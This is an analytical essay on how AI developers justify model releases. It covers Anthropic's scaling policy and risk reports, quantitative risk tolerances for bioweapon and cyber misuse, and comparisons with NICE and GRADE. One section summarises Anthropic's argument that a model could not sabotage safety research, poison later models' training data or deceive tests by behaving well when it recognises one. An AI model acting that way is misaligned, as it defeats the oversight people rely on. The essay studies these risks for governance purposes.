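Under the new policy, developers should make a "strong argument" about four kinds of danger: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For known weapons, for example, developers should argue that neither use of their products nor theft of their models will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

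However, this is a recommendation to the whole industry, and even Anthropic, the company most associated with the second view, has adopted it only in part. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendation regardless of what competitors do. It commits to keeping its protections against known weapons at least as strong as ASL-3, and to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports. It promises to delay a model until it has a strong argument only if the model could dramatically accelerate research and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one like it. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of its own.

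Anthropic revised the policy four times by July, twice rewording the threshold for automated research. In April it clarified that the threshold refers to a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not in researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if it would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A policy built on arguments still needs thresholds to determine when an argument is due, and those thresholds are no easier to write.

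#### What a risk report must contain

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Each report must include:

- the threats Anthropic considered, and why it chose them
- test results and other evidence about what the models can do and how they behave
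- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- the risk that remains from each threat, and an overall assessment
- a risk-benefit determination, in which Anthropic explains whether and why the benefits justify the risks
- changes in its safeguards since the last report, and its plans.

Most releases therefore don't get their own risk report. But when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any model whose main risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of the new model.

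Specialists on Anthropic's staff draft the report, and the company collects internal criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about any release that depends on it. They must share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects board members. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Version 3.0 of the policy required comments from "separate internal reviewers". Version 3.4 requires only that Anthropic solicit "comprehensive internal feedback", which could come from the drafters' own colleagues. In practice, Anthropic has had an internal Stress-Testing Team, which received the unredacted risk report on Mythos Preview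 in April.

#### From evidence to a rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February contains a detailed argument about sabotage. Anthropic's staff use Opus 4.6 heavily, so it might be able to tamper with safety research or with the training of later models. The case that it won't rests on four claims:

1. Experience with earlier models, and the way Anthropic trains them, give little reason to expect dangerous goals.
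2. Tests of the model's behaviour found no such goals.
3. The model could not have deceived those tests. The evidence includes its unreliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to commit sabotage, and exercises with deliberately misaligned models.
4. The model has little ability to reason in ways that people can't read, or to carry out long software projects.

The test results in claim 2 are weak evidence without claim 3, because a model with bad intentions might behave well whenever it recognised a test. Anthropic then describes its monitoring and security and examines eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models or corrupting decisions inside a government. It concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

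It gives the same rating to known chemical and biological weapons. It rates the risk from automated research "very low", although METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support this. It rates the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. A reader can follow the sabotage argument claim by claim, but the executive summary attaches no probabilities to the ratings, so it is hard to say what evidence would have raised one by a level.

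The risk-benefit determination is much less detailed. Anthropic devotes about four pages to the benefits of its work, and less than one to the overall risk and whether the benefits justify it. It concludes that its activities pass "a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things. That reasoning would support almost any release that helped Anthropic stay competitive.

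Part of the February case later failed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in the August report that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with those filters off. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so the gap must have been open in February, when the company cited its filters as a reason for thinking the risk very low. It has since downgraded that verdict. Better argument would not have helped here, because someone needed to check that the filters were on.

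### Objections, and Anthropic's replies

Critics of version 3 object most often to its flexibility, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy's fundamental design principle. A "strong argument" is no better defined than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", and Anthropic admits in the policy that developers may differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment. Anthropic says third parties should eventually judge the arguments, preferably under regulation, but until they do, the developer decides whether its own argument is strong.

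The change also upset people who had taken the old policy as a promise to pause. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic broke promises that many had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), note that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. But Anthropic did not correct people who believed the commitment was binding. Williams and Freund also think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would alarm the public and perhaps governments, while a report that called the risk unacceptable and justified deployment anyway would not have the same effect.

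Anthropic replies that it always described the policy as a living document and that its existing protections remain in place. Since version 3.1, the policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause when it thinks it should. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, invoked the escape clause and played down the risk, or admitted that it would not pause alone, and they prefer the last option. They also report Anthropic's point that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because this would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

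These are good reasons to have changed the policy, but they give outsiders little reason to rely on the new one. If competition justified dropping the pause commitment in February, it could later justify dropping the commitment to risk reports.

Another objection is that the developer wants its safety case to succeed. Everyone who chooses the tests, writes the argument or approves it works for a company that earns money from the release. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework". In its defence, Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and requires outside review in limited circumstances.

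The August report is better evidence that the process can produce unwelcome conclusions. In it, Anthropic disclosed the missing filters and, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of risk reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because the company was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. He added that this held only if the company was not leaving out the worst.

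It is less clear whether the arguments have changed what Anthropic releases. In the same report, the company disclosed that it had no plan to release "Model 2", an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But companies withhold models for many reasons, including cost. Version 3.4 sets no level of risk at which Anthropic must withhold a model, except in the special cases involving competitors. The higher misalignment rating was still in force when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and the policy did not determine whether "low" risk was acceptable.

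## Third view: estimated harm should be compared with a set tolerance

People who hold the third view want numbers in place of ratings such as "low". Someone would decide in advance how much harm is tolerable, and the developer would estimate how much harm a release would add. The release would go ahead only if the estimate was below the limit.

### The case for estimating harm

Capability matters only as a proxy for harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that developers who rely on capability thresholds never measure risk itself. They therefore can't tell how far their safeguards reduce it, or whether the reduction is enough. OpenAI, for example, published no estimate of the harm that might come from the jailbreaks Astra failed to refuse.

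Some other hazardous industries state how much harm they accept. In the United States, reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years, according to *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024). The Federal Aviation Administration allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calculates as one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. NICE similarly compares a treatment's cost-effectiveness with a published threshold.

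A tolerance would also help determine how good the safeguards must be, which the first view left open. Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards as linked, so that any two determine the third. A board that had agreed on a tolerance and measured the model's capability could calculate what share of attacks its filters must stop, rather than choosing a figure such as 99% because it sounds strict.

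### How probabilistic risk assessment works

Probabilistic risk assessment means estimating how likely harmful events are, and how severe, by tracing the paths that lead to them. It became prominent in the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers later adopted it, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) recount in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Applied to the misuse of an AI model, it goes roughly like this:

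1. Analysts choose a threat scenario, consisting of an attacker, a target and a method.
2. They break the attack into steps and estimate the attacker's chance of completing each one without AI.
3. They estimate the same chances for an attacker who has the model.
4. They estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, and how much damage a success does.
5. They combine all this, including the uncertainty in each estimate, into a range for the expected harm per year.

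If every step of an attack is necessary, the chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. An attack with four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Suppose an evaluation shows that a new model is very good at breaking into networks, which is the first step, and analysts raise their estimate for that step to 90%. The attack now succeeds about 11% of the time. But if the last step is a physical one that succeeds only 1% of the time, with or without AI, the same improvement raises the total from 0.13% to 0.23%.

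The 90% has to come from a person's judgement of what a test score means for a real attacker, not from the evaluation itself. Murray and colleagues describe one way to collect such judgements. They built risk models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing to espionage by states. For each step of an attack, they picked a relevant set of test tasks, such as Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag exercises. They asked cybersecurity experts to imagine an attacker whose AI model could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate that attacker's chance of completing the step. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts discussed their answers and then estimated again. A computer then drew values at random from the experts' ranges and multiplied them together, many times over. This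 technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

The work is laborious. One scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, required 50 estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 experts the team approached agreed to take part. To cover all nine scenarios, the team had a language model simulate five experts, and one real expert checked the results for implausible values. These estimates suggested that the AI systems of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. But in the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase than the simulated ones, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for attackers without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored that estimate.

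Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that critics could say which estimate they dispute. They also assumed that attackers had unrestricted use of the AI model, so their results don't account for safeguards, which a board would need to know about before a release.

### From a laboratory trial to deaths per year

Luca Righetti of GovAI has gone furthest in connecting a specific test result to a specific harm. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti considers individuals or very small groups trying to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. Suppose a trial found that AI help enabled 10 more in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory. Suppose also that AI could help them write attack plans that a panel of security experts judged satisfactory.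 Righetti asks how much more likely an epidemic would then be if the developers added no safeguards.

The risk model has six inputs: how many people have the means, what share of them could make a virus, what share could carry out the plan without being stopped, what share would try in a given year, how likely a released virus is to kill at least 10,000 people, and how many would die if it did. The AI model changes some of them:

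| | Without the AI model | With it | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs who could make the virus | 20% | 40% | Judgement |
| Science and engineering graduates who could | 1% | 11% | The trial |
| Other people who could | 0.1% | 1% | Judgement |
| Graduates who would try each year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million | Judgement |
| Other people who would try each year | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million | Judgement |
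| **Chance of an epidemic each year** | 0.15% | 1.05% | Calculated |
| **Expected deaths each year** | 2,000 | 14,000 | Calculated |

The trial would directly support only one of the five changes, the one to the graduates' success rate. When Righetti varies that rate alone, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year even at a 10% success rate. Much of the rest of the increase in expected deaths comes from assuming that the model would also help other people and that more people would try once they expected to succeed. Both assumptions are plausible, but a laboratory trial can't test either.

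The share of people who would attempt an attack is especially hard to estimate. Past attempts at biological and similar attacks suggest about 0.01 per million graduates a year, while the rate of assassination attempts on US presidents would suggest 0.1. In Righetti's survey, estimates for graduates ranged from below 0.01 to 100. Because of such disagreements, expected deaths with the AI model could plausibly be anywhere from 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

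Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and made their own estimates. In their median estimate, the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft first. Even so, some of their ranges didn't overlap.

Other surveys suggest how much the answer depends on the question. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. But forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts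 Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that even if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of an outbreak would only double. Most of them had slightly lowered their forecasts after seeing the results of a real trial, and their estimates had moved closer together. This is some reason to think better evidence can narrow these disagreements.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Ruth and Tom's company has a model that could help people carry out a mass-casualty attack. Each year 1,000 people attempt one, and without the model each has a one-in-a-million chance of success. For anyone who gets past the safeguards, the model raises that chance to five in a million, an increase of 0.000004. The company has set a tolerance of 0.001 added successful attacks a year, or one every thousand years. Ruth and Tom accept all of this and disagree only about the safeguards.

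Ruth thinks the safeguards stop 90% of attempts to use the model:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.000004 = 0.0004 added attacks a year

Tom thinks they stop only 50%:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.000004 = 0.002 added attacks a year

Ruth would release the model because her estimate is less than half the tolerance, while Tom wouldn't because his is twice the tolerance. If the board thought each of them equally likely to be right, the expected harm would be 0.0012, slightly above the tolerance. The break-even point for the filters is 75%, so the board needs to find out whether they reach it.

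The company probably knows less about this number than any other. Its testers can measure the share of harmful requests the filters block, but the formula uses the share of attackers they stop, and an attacker whose request is blocked can try again. Ruth could therefore be right about the share of requests blocked and Tom about the share of attackers stopped. The number of attackers is also uncertain, but it would have to exceed 2,500 to change Ruth's recommendation.

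Safeguards are just as decisive in a calculation based on real data. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. They then multiply that figure by an exposure factor for each form of release. The factor is 1 for a public programming interface, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for published weights. Their benchmark is $1 billion a year, adapted from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's AI safety law. To stay below it, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

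Nobody has measured whether any system of vetted access achieves that, and Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure factors themselves. Their starting figure is also very uncertain, since cybercrime could cost anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimated harm from public access exceeds the benchmark across that whole range, and the harm from internal use is clearly below it, but the harm from restricted access may fall on either side. So the estimate is least useful for restricted access, the option Anthropic chose for Mythos Preview.

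Even the verdict on public access should be treated with some caution. The $1 billion in the California law refers to damage from a single incident, whereas most of the $68 billion comes from many small crimes such as phishing. The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI. Anterola and colleagues reply that if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from those crimes, about $18 billion would remain.

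### Who should set the tolerance, and at what level

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratically legitimate process. Until that happens, they think developers should publish their own tolerances, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Wasil and colleagues also want regulators to set the limits, and want each developer to have to prove that it stays below them.

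At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 27 countries and the European Union also said they would define such thresholds before the next summit, due in France in February 2025. In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues reported in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that no set of thresholds was yet authoritative and generally accepted.

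Researchers have suggested levels mostly as illustrations, and these vary enormously. Wasil and colleagues give examples of 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for one from cyberattacks, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation. Campos and colleagues give the example of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Siméon Campos is an author of both papers. The harms are not identical, but a regulator using these examples for guidance on cyberattacks would find figures that differ by a factor of 10,000.

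A usable tolerance also has to specify a period and whether it covers one developer's risk or the combined risk from all developers. The table in *Affirmative safety* gives no period, and 1 in 100,000 per year is a much looser limit than 1 in 100,000 per century. If ten developers each add 0.001 attacks a year, the public faces an additional 0.01 attacks a year. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, so a regulator would have to divide it among companies. No regulator can yet enforce a shared limit, although Anterola and colleagues think the EU's code of practice for AI might provide a way to do so.

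### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of an accident by testing pumps and valves separately and combining their failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that AI models can't be divided into parts and tested this way, that their behaviour changes with new training and new settings, and that many of the harms have no precedent. Unlike faulty equipment, attackers also adapt. Even some supporters of risk modelling partly agree. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) accepts that quantitative methods are not always feasible or appropriate. Anterola and colleagues decided that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a numerical limit.

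Critics can add that a figure such as 0.0004 looks like a measurement, and that a busy executive may not ask where it came from. A company that wants to release a model could also adjust a few inputs, each within its plausible range, until the estimate fell below the tolerance.

The usual reply is that every release decision implies a number anyway. If Tom approves the model while believing that the filters stop half of all attackers, he has accepted one added attack every 500 years, even if he never writes that down. Campos and colleagues argue that developers already set a tolerance through their choice of safeguards, but that most outsiders can't tell what it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Google DeepMind's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance and urged the company to state the one it uses, since it "nonetheless will operate with one". Publishing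 the inputs also makes it harder to adjust them quietly. Righetti put the bioterrorism model online so readers can substitute their own assumptions.

This reply is a good argument for stating a tolerance, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell whether a model meets it. The risk Tom has accepted, one attack in 500 years, depends on there being 1,000 attempts a year and an uplift of four in a million, and it is a guess if those figures are guesses.

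A very rough estimate is sometimes enough to make a decision. Righetti puts the increase in the annual chance of an epidemic at about 1 percentage point, with a range from 0.1 to 10. If a regulator set the limit for that risk at 1 in 100,000 per year, even the bottom of the range would be 100 times the limit. Safeguards that removed 90% of that increase would still leave it at 10 times the limit, so the regulator could reject the release without a more precise estimate.

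When the estimates fall on both sides of the limit, comparing them with it doesn't settle whether to release the model. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact probabilities. Bands reflect the uncertainty more honestly, but they wouldn't help Ruth and Tom. Her estimate lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, his lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the limit is 1 in 1,000. They would have to delay the release and test the filters again, or restrict access enough that even Tom's estimate fell below the limit.

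## How health technology assessment bodies turn evidence into recommendations

Ruth's and Tom's estimates fell on either side of their company's limit, so the board couldn't use the limit to decide whether to release the model. NICE's committees often face the same difficulty with medicines that may or may not be worth their price. They have a published range of acceptable costs and a procedure for challenging a company's evidence, and they may recommend a medicine above the range or reject one below it.

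### One medicine's route through NICE

Suppose a company has developed a medicine for a progressive lung disease. In a two-year trial, patients who took it lived longer and spent less time in hospital than patients on standard care. The steps below follow the March 2026 version of NICE's appraisal manual (NICE, 2022).

Before the company submits its evidence, NICE writes a scope that defines which patients the appraisal covers, which outcomes matter, and which existing treatments are the comparators. The choice of comparator matters because a new medicine can look impressive beside a treatment that few doctors still use. Patient groups, doctors' organisations, the company and others normally have 28 days to comment on a draft of the scope.

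The company then has 56 days to submit a systematic review of the evidence and an economic model that projects future costs and health. It must give NICE full access to the model's code. Its medical director signs a statement that the company has disclosed all the trial data needed to address the scope, and the company must allow regulators to pass on the data they hold.

An external assessment group of independent academics looks for weaknesses in the submission. It can ask the company for further analyses, or change the assumptions in the company's model and run it again. In this case the company has assumed the benefit lasts as long as patients take the medicine. The group objects that nobody has observed patients beyond two years, and reruns the model with a benefit that fades.

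The evidence next goes to an appraisal committee, whose members come from the health service, universities, industry, regulation and the general public. Two or three members present the topic. Meetings are usually online and open to the public and the press. Company representatives answer questions, and clinical and patient experts help clarify the evidence. The committee then meets in private to discuss confidential information, such as price discounts, and agree on its recommendation, normally by consensus. NICE staff stay in the room but take no part in the decision.

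If the committee intends to reject the medicine, or restrict it more than the company and the experts proposed, NICE normally publishes draft guidance and allows 28 days for comments. The draft explains how the committee interpreted the evidence and which assumptions it preferred. The company can respond with new arguments or a lower price. The committee usually meets again before it agrees the final draft. The company and some other participants can then appeal against that draft. After NICE publishes final guidance recommending a medicine, the health service normally has three months to make funding available.

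The committee can also recommend a medicine only for some patients, call for more research first, or allow temporary use under managed access while the company collects the missing evidence.

### Cost per QALY

NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, so two years at half of full health also count as one QALY. To judge value for money, the committee looks at the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is the extra cost of the new treatment divided by the extra health it brings:

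(cost of new − cost of old) / (QALYs of new − QALYs of old)

Suppose the lung medicine costs £60,000 per patient over a lifetime, including other care, and patients who take it can expect 3.2 QALYs. Standard care costs £20,000 and gives 2.0 QALYs:

(£60,000 − £20,000) / (3.2 − 2.0) = £40,000 / 1.2 ≈ £33,300 per QALY

NICE's standard range of acceptable ratios is £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. There is a limit because the health service has a fixed budget, so money spent on one medicine is unavailable for other patients. Suppose a medicine costs an extra £40,000 per patient and adds 1.2 QALYs. If the service can buy a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, the same money would have bought 1.6 QALYs, so recommending the medicine loses 0.4 QALYs per patient treated. If a QALY elsewhere costs £35,000, the money would have bought only 1.14, and the medicine produces a small gain. NICE asks for this calculation,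 called net health benefit, at both ends of the range because it doesn't know exactly which treatments a new medicine will displace.

No ratio automatically leads to approval or rejection. Below £25,000, the committee normally recommends the medicine, and if it doesn't, it must explain what it doubts about the model or the estimate. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it must discuss how certain the ratio is and whether other considerations support the medicine. Above £35,000, the higher the ratio, the stronger the case for the medicine must be.

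The range is partly a political choice. According to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*, it was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026. NICE said the new thresholds are meant to support the life sciences sector and the broader economy, and expected them to allow three to five more recommendations a year. The government had also consulted on giving the health secretary a power to direct NICE on its thresholds. At £33,300 per QALY, the lung medicine would have been above the old range but is within the new one on the same evidence.

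### What the committee weighs besides the ratio

The committee can give extra weight to health gains for people with a severe disease. NICE defines severity by how much future health patients lose under current care, compared with other people of the same age and sex. The committee multiplies each QALY gained by 1.2 if patients lose at least 12 QALYs or at least 85% of their expected QALYs, and by 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs or at least 95%.

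If people of the same age can expect 10 QALYs, the lung patients lose 8, or 80%, and the medicine gets no extra weight. If the patients were younger and could otherwise expect 15 QALYs, they would lose 13. The medicine's gain of 1.2 QALYs would then count as 1.44, and the ratio would fall to about £27,800.

The committee may also consider effects on health inequalities and benefits that QALYs don't capture. According to NICE, the limit for treatments of some very rare diseases starts at £100,000 per QALY and can reach £300,000, because companies find it hard to develop medicines and gather evidence for so few patients.

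#### An uncertain ratio

The ratio of £33,300 per QALY depends on a forecast of how long the benefit will last, so NICE asks for the probability that the medicine is good value at each end of the range, and for the results under other plausible assumptions. Analysts can also calculate a switching value, the point at which an uncertain input would change the decision. Here it is 1.14 QALYs, because a smaller gain would push the ratio above £35,000. The company's estimate of 1.2 is only about 5% higher.

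NICE instructs committees to consider how likely a wrong decision is and how it would affect patients and the health service. They should normally be more cautious when the evidence is less certain, and ask for stronger evidence when a medicine would greatly affect the health service's resources. They can accept more uncertainty for rare diseases, for children, and for innovative and complex technologies, where good evidence is hard to produce. But they should be wary of accepting it if the company could reasonably have produced better evidence.

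Suppose the academics' version of the model gives a gain of only 0.9 QALYs, and so a ratio of £44,400. The committee thinks 1.0 is most plausible, which makes the ratio £40,000. It rejects the medicine in draft and says it would accept a ratio of up to £30,000. The company then offers a discount that cuts the extra cost per patient, and so the ratio, to £28,000, and the committee recommends the medicine. The discount reduces what the health service pays for a benefit that may fade, but it provides no new evidence about how long the benefit lasts.

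### How GRADE rates certainty

Committees at NICE discuss the certainty of evidence case by case. Many other panels, especially those that write guidelines for doctors, rate it on a standard scale called GRADE, developed by an international working group founded in 2000. *The GRADE evidence-to-decision framework* (Neumann, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than 90 organisations use GRADE, including the World Health Organization (WHO).

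GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from studies that merely observe patients usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating, by one level or more, for any of five reasons:

- **Risk of bias.** The way researchers ran a study may have distorted its result, for example because patients knew which treatment they were getting.
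- **Inconsistency.** Studies of the same question reach different results, and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness.** The studies involved different patients, treatments or outcomes from those the decision is about.
- **Imprecision.** The studies were so small that the true effect could be large or negligible.
- **Publication bias.** Researchers or companies may have left disappointing results unpublished.

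Suppose the lung trial enrolled patients in their fifties, although most people with the disease are over 70, and few patients in either group died. Reviewers might lower their rating of the evidence on survival from high to low, taking off one level for indirectness and another for imprecision. They might still rate the evidence on hospital stays as moderate, because reviewers using GRADE rate each outcome separately. They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, such as when an effect is so large that bias is unlikely to explain it.

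A panel decides whether each recommendation is strong or conditional. A strong recommendation means that almost everyone who understood the facts would want the treatment, while a conditional one means that many would want it and many would not.

GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence because the two can differ. Good trials may show with high certainty that a drug prevents a few strokes and causes a similar number of serious bleeds. The recommendation should still be conditional, because patients reasonably disagree about which risk is worse. Conversely, a panel may strongly recommend a cheap and fairly harmless antidote to a deadly poison on weak evidence, although GRADE treats such cases as exceptions. If a panel published only one combined grade, readers couldn't tell whether it doubted the evidence or found the choice close.

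### The evidence-to-decision framework

After rating the certainty of the evidence, a panel must still decide what to recommend. The GRADE working group therefore developed the evidence-to-decision framework, a form on which a panel records its question, assessment and conclusions. *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* (Moberg, Oxman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the question section with a WHO recommendation. The question was whether women's groups that meet regularly to identify and solve problems in pregnancy and childbirth work better than usual care. The outcomes included antenatal visits, births in health facilities, and deaths of mothers and babies. Panel members also declare their interests at this stage.

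The assessment consists of questions that vary a little with the kind of decision. In the usual version there are twelve:

1. Is the problem a priority?
2. How large are the benefits?
3. How large are the harms?
4. How certain is the evidence about these effects?
5. How much do people value each outcome, and do they differ?
6. Does the balance of benefits and harms favour the option or the alternative?
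7. How much would the option cost?
8. How certain is the evidence about cost?
9. Is the option cost-effective?
10. Would it make health more or less equal?
11. Would the people affected accept it?
12. Is it feasible?

For each question, a technical team summarises the research and adds other relevant information, such as local conditions. The panel then chooses an answer, such as "probably yes", from a short list. The framework has no formula for combining the answers, so two panels could agree on all twelve and still make different recommendations. But it makes disagreements easier to locate. If half the panel opposes a treatment because of its harms and half supports it because of its benefits, the form shows whether they disagree about the size of the effects or about how much those effects matter.

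#### A panel that disagreed

One of the first panels to use the framework advised WHO on bedaquiline, a drug for tuberculosis that resists the main antibiotics. WHO published the panel's conclusions in 2013. The panel used an early version of the form with fewer questions, and the main points were these:

| Question | Evidence or judgement |
|---|---|
| Benefits | In the main trial, 58% of patients were cured after 120 weeks when doctors added bedaquiline to their other drugs, compared with 32% when they added a placebo |
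| Harms | 10 of 79 patients on bedaquiline died, compared with 2 of 81 on placebo; the drug can also disturb the heart's rhythm |
| Certainty of the evidence | Very low |
| Balance of benefits and harms | No consensus. Ten members voted that the benefits outweighed the harms, four voted that they did not, and two abstained |
| Cost-effectiveness | Probably good value in most settings, but unclear in low-income ones |
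| Recommendation | Conditional: doctors may add bedaquiline to the treatment of adults, with informed consent and close monitoring |

A reader who opposes the recommendation can see from this record what to dispute. The trial had too few deaths, only twelve in all, to establish whether the drug caused the extra deaths or they happened by chance. The panel recommended the drug anyway because these patients had few other options. Data from many more patients later eased the concern about deaths. By 2019 WHO strongly recommended the drug for adults on longer courses of treatment and rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate.

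### Ratings that combine size and certainty

GRADE leaves the panel to weigh the size of an effect against its certainty. Two other bodies publish ratings that combine them.

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) assesses how much benefit a new medicine adds compared with existing treatment. It describes the certainty of an added benefit as proof, an indication or a hint. Two good randomised trials with similar results can provide proof, one good trial usually provides an indication, and one trial with a high risk of bias usually provides a hint. IQWiG also rates the extent of the benefit, mostly as major, considerable or minor.

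To rate the extent, IQWiG uses the cautious end of the estimate. Suppose a trial finds that patients on a new medicine have 0.80 times the risk of death of patients on the old one. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 0.70 to 0.92. IQWiG looks at the 0.92:

| Upper end of the interval for risk of death | Added benefit |
|---|---|
| Below 0.85 | Major |
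| 0.85 to just under 0.95 | Considerable |
| 0.95 to just under 1 | Minor |

If this result comes from a single good trial, the verdict is "an indication of considerable added benefit". A smaller trial might find a relative risk of 0.70, which looks better, but the benefit would count only as minor because the interval runs from 0.50 to 0.98. For less serious outcomes, such as mild symptoms, IQWiG requires larger effects. A separate body, the Federal Joint Committee, makes the formal decision on added benefit, and the company then negotiates a price with the health insurers.

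The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a private American non-profit organisation, places each treatment on an evidence matrix. One axis is the net health benefit compared with an alternative (negative, comparable, small or substantial), and the other is how certain the reviewers are. When certainty is high, the treatment gets a single letter: A for a substantial benefit, B for a small one, C for no real difference and D for net harm.

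When certainty is moderate, the rating covers a range. A treatment gets B+ if reviewers are confident of at least a small benefit and think it might be substantial. "Promising but inconclusive" means the treatment probably does no worse than the alternative and may do better, with a small chance of net harm. When certainty is low, the rating is I, for insufficient. The institute analyses cost separately, and independent panels then vote in public on whether the evidence shows a benefit. Their votes have no legal force, although American insurers use the reports.

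IQWiG's method is easier to reproduce, because anyone with the trial results can look up the extent of the benefit. But it treats an interval ending at 0.94 quite differently from one ending at 0.96, and the cut-offs are conventions. The American ratings depend more on the reviewers' judgement, but they distinguish a treatment known to have a small benefit from one whose benefit is uncertain but may be large. IQWiG could rate both as "minor".

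### Whether these structures shape decisions

A committee could follow all these steps and still decide on instinct. *The normative grounds for NICE decision-making* (Charlton, 2022) reviewed 29 studies of how NICE committees decided between 1999 and 2019. Cost-effectiveness clearly affected their decisions. The largest analysis, of decisions up to the end of 2011, estimated that a treatment costing £27,000 per QALY had a 75% chance of being recommended. The chance fell to 50% at £40,000 and 25% at £52,000.

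NICE's official range at the time was £20,000 to £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year, but committees were often willing to go above it. Charlton found that ten other factors also influenced decisions, including clinical need, innovation, rarity and budget impact. NICE asks committees to weigh several of these, but others, such as pressure from interested parties, are harder to justify. Many of the studies covered appraisals from before 2009, so the cost-effectiveness ratio may matter less today than their findings suggest.

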